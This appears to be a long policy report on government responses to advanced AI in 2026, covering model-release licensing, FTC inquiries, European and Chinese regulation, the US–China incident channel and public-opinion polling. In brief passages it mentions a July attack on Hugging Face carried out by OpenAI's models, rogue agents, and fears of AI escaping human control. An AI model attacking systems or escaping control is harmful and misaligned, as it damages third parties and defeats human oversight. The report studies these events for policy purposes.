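On this evidence, "licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. A company needed the government's agreement to release its model to the public, and it had just seen a rival punished. However, an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and outsiders can see none of these here. A second article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a statute behind it. An informal system is harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to take to court.

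Few of the critics oppose all government power over releases. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Ted Lieu, one of the four members who questioned Lutnick, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Any such law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build speech protections into any licensing system.

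### The slower route through consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act on AI using powers it already has. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

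The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. An AI company that boasts about its safeguards could face a deception case if internal records show that they often failed. The unfairness test would suit a case about a model that leaks its users' data, but would be awkward to apply to a future catastrophe.

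An inquiry like this can take years, so it cannot delay a launch planned for next week, but it can still change a company's products. Anthropic warned that the investigation might bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC can also make a company delete a model. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos.

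### ChatGPT in Italy and DeepSeek

Italy was the first Western country to block a leading chatbot. On 30 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A bug in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it, and did not check whether users were children. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, and its order did not mention how capable ChatGPT was.

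OpenAI blocked Italian users and then negotiated. It restored the service with the same model on 28 April, after publishing more information about its training data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data, and asking Italian users to confirm their age. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

The block briefly disrupted some work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

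The Garante could move so quickly partly because OpenAI had no EU headquarters at the time. OpenAI has since set one up in Ireland, so the Irish regulator now leads on its cases. Another national authority can still act alone in an emergency, but its measures can last no more than three months.

The Chinese company DeepSeek faced a wider range of restrictions after it released R1 in January 2025. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked what data it collected, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's privacy regulator won more cooperation by negotiating. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads in February and resumed them in late April, after revising its privacy policy. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent.

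Other governments restricted only official use. Taiwan, Australia and Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices within about two weeks of R1's release. The governments used their authority over their own equipment, and officials mainly cited the risk that data would reach the Chinese state.

| Restriction | Legal ground | Duration | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | GDPR | About four weeks | Privacy information, objection form, age checks |
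| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | GDPR | No end date set | The app left Italian app stores |
| DeepSeek downloads in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy law, by agreement | About ten weeks | Revised privacy policy |
| DeepSeek on Australian government devices, 2025 | Government security rules | No end date set | Nothing in the product |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US export controls | 18 days | New filter and three promises |
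| GPT-5.6, 2026 | None; the company agreed to a request | About 12 days | More testing before the public release |

In the cases where restrictions ended, the developer wanted access to the market and could fix a specific fault. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante left little to negotiate. Bans on official devices are based on who owns the company and where the data goes, so the developer has no specific fault to fix.

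None of these powers can recall copies of a model once its weights are published. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model and run it privately, whatever happened to the app. Commerce could cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide only because Anthropic kept the model on servers it controlled. If officials later judged a published model dangerous, a withdrawal order would stop new downloads from the developer but would not affect existing copies.

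### Powers held in reserve

The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders when necessary or appropriate for national defence. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. That power is better suited to managing a shortage of computer chips than to withdrawing a dangerous chatbot. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to get Anthropic's models on its own terms, which is nearly the opposite of withdrawing them. The act also lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI used this power to make developers report large training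 runs. Most of the act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so officials would first need to check that the power they wanted was still in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is broader. It lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. An American model that is dangerous in anyone's hands fits this test poorly. The act also forbids controls on informational materials, and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that limit to stop Trump's ban on TikTok downloads. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the act would have been an even weaker basis for the June letter than export law was.

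A related order from 2019 lets Commerce prohibit technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control if it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The order could plausibly be used against a Chinese model, but not against an American one.

The EU has the clearest power to remove a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Act sets a stricter condition for a milder measure. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Act doesn't state this condition for withdrawal, although EU law requires every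 measure to be proportionate. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

Britain would have to rely on Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which no government has used, even during the Covid pandemic. It lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. The act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to the supply of money, which would cover the payments outage that officials feared when they called in the banks in April. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, new rules must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. Each measure must also be proportionate. The regulations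 lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

An AGI announcement alone would almost certainly fail the British test, because a claim about a model's general ability does not identify any imminent damage. A finding that a released model was helping attackers break into payment systems might pass it. Even then, the regulations would apply only within the United Kingdom, so ministers could order British companies to block access to an American model but could not make its developer switch it off.

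## Responses in China, Europe and Britain, and contact between governments

A government cannot order a model withdrawn if the model runs on servers in another country. Officials outside the United States who were worried about GPT-6 Astra could restrict its use at home, build up their own AI industry, or ask the US government for information and restraint. By the end of September 2026, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government had published rules for using it.

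### What Chinese warnings say about policy

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported on 14 September that warnings from Anthropic researchers about losing control of AI had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Chinese security officials also gave their own warnings about AI that month. Digital Journal's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quoted the hedge fund founder Kevin Xu, who saw "more similarities than differences" between China and the United States on AI safety.

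On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. About two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the danger of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves at a runaway pace. The essay warned that such systems might come to pursue aims that people never wanted, and that humanity might not survive the result. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

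The essay is good evidence of what people in the Party may now say openly. The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and its editors probably wouldn't print a piece about human extinction if the leadership considered the subject forbidden. But the essay isn't binding, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. It also doesn't call for slowing AI development.

The planning agency's promise is closer to a decision, because the agency helps to write national policy. But only the national legislature can pass a law, and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 before dropping it in 2025. China moves much faster when a regulator issues narrower rules. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and they took effect that August. A draft from that regulator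 would be better evidence of policy than another essay.

A rule about open weights would be especially informative. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and they promote this partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and adapt the models for defence. Limiting publication would hurt those companies in a way that a general warning would not.

### Europe and Britain

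Since Astra's launch, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents about the model. Its AI Office can do so confidentially, so the public record doesn't reliably show how closely the office has examined Astra.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, and much of it concerned competitiveness and computing capacity. According to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of the wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. The gigafactories would average a little over €4 billion each and together account for at most 6% of that sum. These figures were plans and estimates, and the leaders' discussion did not commit the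 money.

Europeans had a reason to want their own computing capacity before the AGI claim, so the Dublin meeting may not have been only a response to it. In June an American export order had cut off their access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, and they had no say in when it was restored.

Britain's best-documented response was technical. AISI's reports on Astra in September and December gave ministers evidence about the model but no power over it. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Such a law could give AISI a legal right to the access that developers grant voluntarily, at least for models sold in Britain.

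For now, AISI depends on American companies and, indirectly, on the American government. The Commerce Department's June letter, read literally, required a licence even for the British government testers who had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Such cooperation could stop just when an ally most wants to check a dangerous model.

A wider network of testing institutes has existed since November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, and they have run joint tests to compare their methods. China is not a founding member, so its contact with Washington on AI has gone mainly through diplomats and economic officials.

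### From a proposal to an agreement

On Sunday 20 September, 17 days after Greg Brockman's AGI claim, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the AI talks left out US chip export controls, the most contentious issue, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

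China's commerce ministry described the AI talks four days later as the first held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then confirmed that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese confirmation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

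ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The American name could mislead, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, while the White House uses "super intelligence" for the whole field. Neither government was saying that anyone had built AGI.

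Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

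Within about a week of the summit, Trump seemed to turn against working with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2 October 2026). On 3 October, Bessent told Axios that the United States would propose an incident warning system to China. Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026) reports this plan alongside Trump's statement that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

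These statements are consistent if the leaders agreed only that a channel should exist and left officials to propose how it would work. Trump may also distinguish a channel for warnings, which limits nobody, from a safety deal that might slow American companies. Still, a Chinese official would have had good reason to wonder whether Bessent spoke for the president.

The United Nations is another forum, where the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Neither can impose rules on a developer. Trump used his September 2026 address to the UN to promote his new name for AI, and his administration also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern the technology.

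### What the channel would carry

The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and even the clearest recent case, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, is ambiguous. Washington might call it a domestic crime because both companies are American, while Beijing might reply that the same agents could have broken into a Chinese company.

An AGI announcement would probably not count as an incident under any definition, since nothing has gone wrong when a company says its model is very capable. If the channel were limited to incidents, China would learn about the next Astra from the news. To cover such announcements, the two governments would also have to agree to notify each other of dangerous abilities, which would mean telling a rival about a company's unreleased product.

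In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a specific definition of what to report. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Each government controlled its own weapons and could expect to hear quickly if one went missing. AI incidents usually begin inside private companies, and the US government can't pass on what a company hasn't told it. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only a minority of its own incidents.

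A direct line between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, even though the two countries already had military lines. A technical contact point that officials use every week for minor reports might be more reliable than a line kept for emergencies, because the people at each end would know each other.

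### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for closer cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

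The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he said both that it covered "any military decisions" and that it covered only major military operations. The narrower version would leave out most uses of AI in war, such as choosing a single target. Xiong's account of the meeting, from Chinese state media, mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement.

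Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Xi and President Biden set a firmer precedent in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments put that in writing.

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Still missing |
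|---|---|---|
| Regular US–China dialogue on AI | Agreed; both governments confirmed it | A published agenda; confirmation that the November round took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in principle; both governments confirmed it | A definition of an incident, contact points and deadlines |
| Notice of incidents that threaten national security | Proposed by the United States in September | Published terms |
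| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | A text and a settled scope |
| "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump as an intention | Any content |
| Global rules on AI | Rejected by the United States | American consent |

### Whether an AGI claim drives rivals apart or together

Some argue that an AGI claim makes rivals speed up. If the first country to build such a system gains a lasting military or economic advantage, news that a competitor is close makes every month of delay riskier. Cutting back on safety work is an obvious way to save time. Even a false claim can have this effect, because a government that waits three months for a good test of the claim may think it has already fallen behind.

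The contrary argument is that an alarming announcement may lead Chinese and American leaders to accept limits they would have refused a month earlier, because it makes the dangers they share harder to ignore. A model that helps criminals attack banks can harm Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and neither government gains when an AI system escapes its developer's control.

The two effects can occur together. Suppose a government values its lead at 100 points and thinks slowing down would give it an 80% chance of losing that lead, for an expected loss of 80 points. Suppose also that continuing at full speed adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster that the government counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The expected loss from that added risk is 50 points, which is less than 80, so the government continues at full speed.

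An AGI announcement might then raise the value of the lead to 150 points and the harm from the disaster to 2,000. The expected loss becomes 120 points for slowing down and 100 for carrying on, so the government still carries on, even though it is much more frightened. But if it could verify that its rival was slowing down too, the chance of losing the lead might fall to 40%. The expected loss from slowing down would then be only 60 points, and slowing down would become the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they show why fear may not be enough to make a government slow down if it can't check what its rival is doing.

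The United States and China were still rivals in the autumn. "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," Bessent said in October, warning that Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones but lacked guardrails. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies could rent. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new limits as a test of the détente. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

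Little of this can be traced to Brockman's claim. The United States first restricted advanced chip sales to China in October 2022, and American and Chinese companies were racing well before September. Showing that the AGI announcement sped up the race would require a change of plan, such as a larger budget or an earlier release date, that officials or executives attributed to Astra. The November chip limits don't meet that standard.

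The US and China have cooperated more than a pure rivalry argument would predict. They went from a proposal to an agreed channel in less than a week. *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (The News International, 2026) reports Bessent's claim that China had had an "epiphany" about the dangers of its own open-source models. He had an interest in presenting the Chinese as having changed their minds, but the *Qiushi* essay suggests that concern in Beijing was real. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust.

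Whether fear of AGI produced the agreement is much less certain. Governments take months to arrange a state visit, so the Washington summit would have happened without Astra, and governments need something to announce at a summit. The risks Bessent and He discussed were rogue agents and attacks by non-state groups, which had been in the news since the Hugging Face attack in July. In September the heads of several American AI companies had also called for slower work on the most advanced models. Trump accepted the channel even though he called warnings of AI doom a hoax.

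What governments would have to give up for each measure explains the pattern better than how afraid they are. A government can take part in a dialogue and a warning line while developing AI as fast as before. Limits on chips or training would affect who leads, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found the two sides still divided on them. Neither government has offered to slow its own developers if the other does the same, and the incident channel, as announced, gives neither a way to check whether the other has slowed down.

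## Measuring public fear of AI

Public fear can explain what governments did after 3 September 2026 only if people were afraid at the time, and the explanation is stronger if they were more afraid than before. Most Americans were already worried about AI months before Greg Brockman's AGI claim. There is little evidence that the claim made them more worried, and some of it conflicts, because few pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after it.

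### What officials can count

Concern is how worried people say they are. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38% of American adults said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Salience is how much an issue matters compared with others, and pollsters often measure it by asking respondents to name the most important issues. A person can be very concerned about AI without considering it when voting.

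Questions about a particular rule are more useful to a legislator. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But the question did not specify what the standards would require, and some supporters would probably change their minds once a bill did. Offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

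Officials can also count actions such as online posts, letters and votes. Figures on news coverage and posts are available the same day, but they don't distinguish fear from curiosity, and a single post can account for much of the activity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic within a week of Astra's launch that was linked to one researcher's resignation post. Letters and calls to legislators take more effort than answering a poll, so they are better evidence that people care about the issue, though an organised campaign can produce thousands of them from a small part of the public. Votes have direct consequences, but only a ballot measure isolates AI from the other issues in an ordinary election.

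### High concern and low salience

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Of those polled, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI.

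In a district with 300,000 voters, about 81,000 would think extinction likely, but only about 6,000 of them would rank AI as a top issue. A legislator would risk few votes by ignoring the subject, but could expect immediate opposition from AI companies after backing a strict bill.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far. Someone who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, still cares about it and might vote on it if two candidates agreed on the rest. The poll also predates the AGI claim by three months.

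Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks opinion could change quickly once a danger becomes real. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If the comparison holds, an accident or a wave of layoffs would make AI matter much more to the public than an AGI announcement would, because an announcement does not immediately change most people's lives.

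Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Although 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, this was less of a political risk to him while the Democrats could not win votes on the issue.

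### What the main polls found

An official could have put the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity at 27% or 73%, depending on the poll. The lower figure came from The Argument, which asked whether extinction was likely, and the higher one from Quinnipiac, which asked whether people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably say no to the first question and yes to the second.

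Wording has less effect on whether negative or positive views are more common. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option.

Much of this worry has little to do with AGI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77% worried about political chaos caused by US rivals, 71% about permanent job losses and 61% about electricity use.

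| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 adults | Will AI put too many people out of work permanently? | 71% concerned |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Will AI do more harm or good in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
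| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Could future AI threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |

Fear has also fallen while AI was improving. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov repeated the question that November, and 36% in a similar survey in late 2024, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. On a broader question, Gallup (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The dip came as models became far more capable, so a government should not assume that alarm will last until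 a bill passes.

### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose 50% of the 1,000 people in one poll say they fear AI, and a few months later 53% of another 1,000 people say so. Both results depend partly on who happened to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation, and for one such poll it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.58 percentage points. Because both polls vary, the standard error of the change is larger:

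√(1.58² + 1.58²) ≈ 2.24 points

The three-point rise is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, about 18 in 100 such pairs of polls would differ by three points or more, so the rise could easily be due to chance. A rise to 56% is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one pair in 100, so this rise is probably real.

Actual polls are less precise than this because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives a "design effect" of 1.67 for its summer survey of 1,320 adults, which means the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. With the same design effect, the rise to 56% in the example would be only 2.1 standard errors. The rise would probably still be real, but an official should want a third poll before telling a minister that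 the public mood had changed.

### Before and after the AGI claim

Quinnipiac asked one question in the same words before and after September. In its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% in the poll published on 30 September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the later one was equally precise, only a change of nearly five points or more would be statistically significant. So the best direct comparison shows no rise, although the polls were six months apart and much else happened in between.

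Other pollsters reported growing public anxiety. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. YouGov published its 18–21 September poll as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about the technology. These reports may not conflict with Quinnipiac's result, since news about extinction could well make people rate AI's risks as more serious without changing what they expect from it at work or at home.

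Two similar poll questions about the pace of AI produced results that aren't quite comparable. In February, 63% of adults in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) chose "too quickly", and in late September 64% in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast". However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while the three AP-NORC answers add up to 99%. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%. An official could therefore use these polls to report either a one-point rise or a fall of about ten points, but neither claim would be sound.

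The clearest change is the widening gap between the parties. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows a similar split since 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

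Some of this may have happened because Trump's supporters adopted his opposition to slowing AI. The split would matter in Congress even if the national average stayed flat, because a bill that once had similar support in both parties would start to look like a Democratic one.

### Experiments on warnings

Polls alone can't show whether warnings about AI change minds, because people who are already worried may read more of them. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who sees which message. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) to test the common complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the damage AI already does.

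In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophic risks throughout.

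This is good evidence against the complaint as a claim about individual people, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it leaves open whether institutions get distracted. A reader can worry about both biased hiring software and rogue AI, but a regulator with 20 specialists has to decide what they work on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the complaint, that extinction talk leads to hype and investment, which draw attention from present harms. ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the talk.

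Hoes and Gilardi's main findings are about concern, and a more worried person does not necessarily support a new law. A 2023 YouGov test comes closer to measuring that support. It asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among people who got no context, 61% among those who first read the case for a pause, and 60% among those who read arguments on both sides. Each group had fewer than about 2,000 people, so even the largest gap could be due to chance.

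The warning may have had so little effect because a majority already favoured the pause. People in both experiments also answered soon after reading, so the results are weak evidence of opinion several months later, when a legislature might vote. Legislators would learn more from an experiment that showed people an AGI announcement, asked them about a specific bill, and interviewed them again months later.

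### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

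Although these votes came two months after Brockman's claim, they were probably not a verdict on AGI. Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and public opinion had turned against data centres well before September. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another poll from early 2026, in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses.

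These complaints also concern things a town can control, since its voters can keep a building and its cooling system out of their area. A local ban might do a lot for someone worried about the water supply, but it would do almost nothing for someone who mainly fears AGI, because the developer can train the same model somewhere else.

General dislike of AI probably added some votes against data centers. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported both dislike of AI and opposition to data centers two weeks before the election. Researchers could separate the two by comparing the results with local votes on warehouses or factories that use as much power and water. The places that voted are also not a random sample of the country, since some measures probably reached the ballot because opponents had already organised.

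The votes do show that people can act on an issue they don't rank highly. Voters are all asked about data centres on the ballot paper, even those who would never name AI among their top two issues. Legislators get no such prompt when they decide which of several hundred bills to spend time on.

### Whether people make up their answers

Sceptics argue that most people have no settled view of AI and invent one when a pollster calls. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about polling in general in 1964, after finding that many people's answers changed almost at random when interviewers later repeated the same questions. His argument seems likely to apply to AI. When Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI, and AI came last among the threats to humanity the survey named. In the same month, 46% told YouGov they were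 concerned about AI ending the human race.

A result from March 2026 also supports the sceptics. YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were concerned. Some people who say they fear AI may be expressing general gloom about technology, though many of YouGov's respondents probably had AI in mind.

The usual reply is that repeated surveys give steady results. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, a share not significantly different from September 2025. In March, 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, the same share as in June 2025. In 2023, YouGov rewrote its extinction survey so that it no longer implied that AI could end humanity or mentioned the proposed pause first, and the result was again 46%.

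Steady totals are weaker evidence that people's opinions are stable than they seem. If half the public answered at random every time, the national percentages would hardly move, because the random changes would cancel out. Converse found his pattern by following the same people over time. Annenberg asked some of the same questions in early 2026 and again that summer. It could do something similar by counting how many members of its panel changed their answers.

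Sceptics have a harder time explaining why the answers lean negative. People who answered at random would choose positive options about as often as negative ones, but in YouGov's March poll only 16% expected mostly or entirely positive effects, a third of the share who expected negative ones. Americans' distrust of AI therefore seems real, if loosely held. Their views on particular policies are probably less firm. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits The Argument, has pointed out that people who support a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment may be picturing $15,000 a year or $50,000.

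## Whether fear speeds up law: theories and past cases

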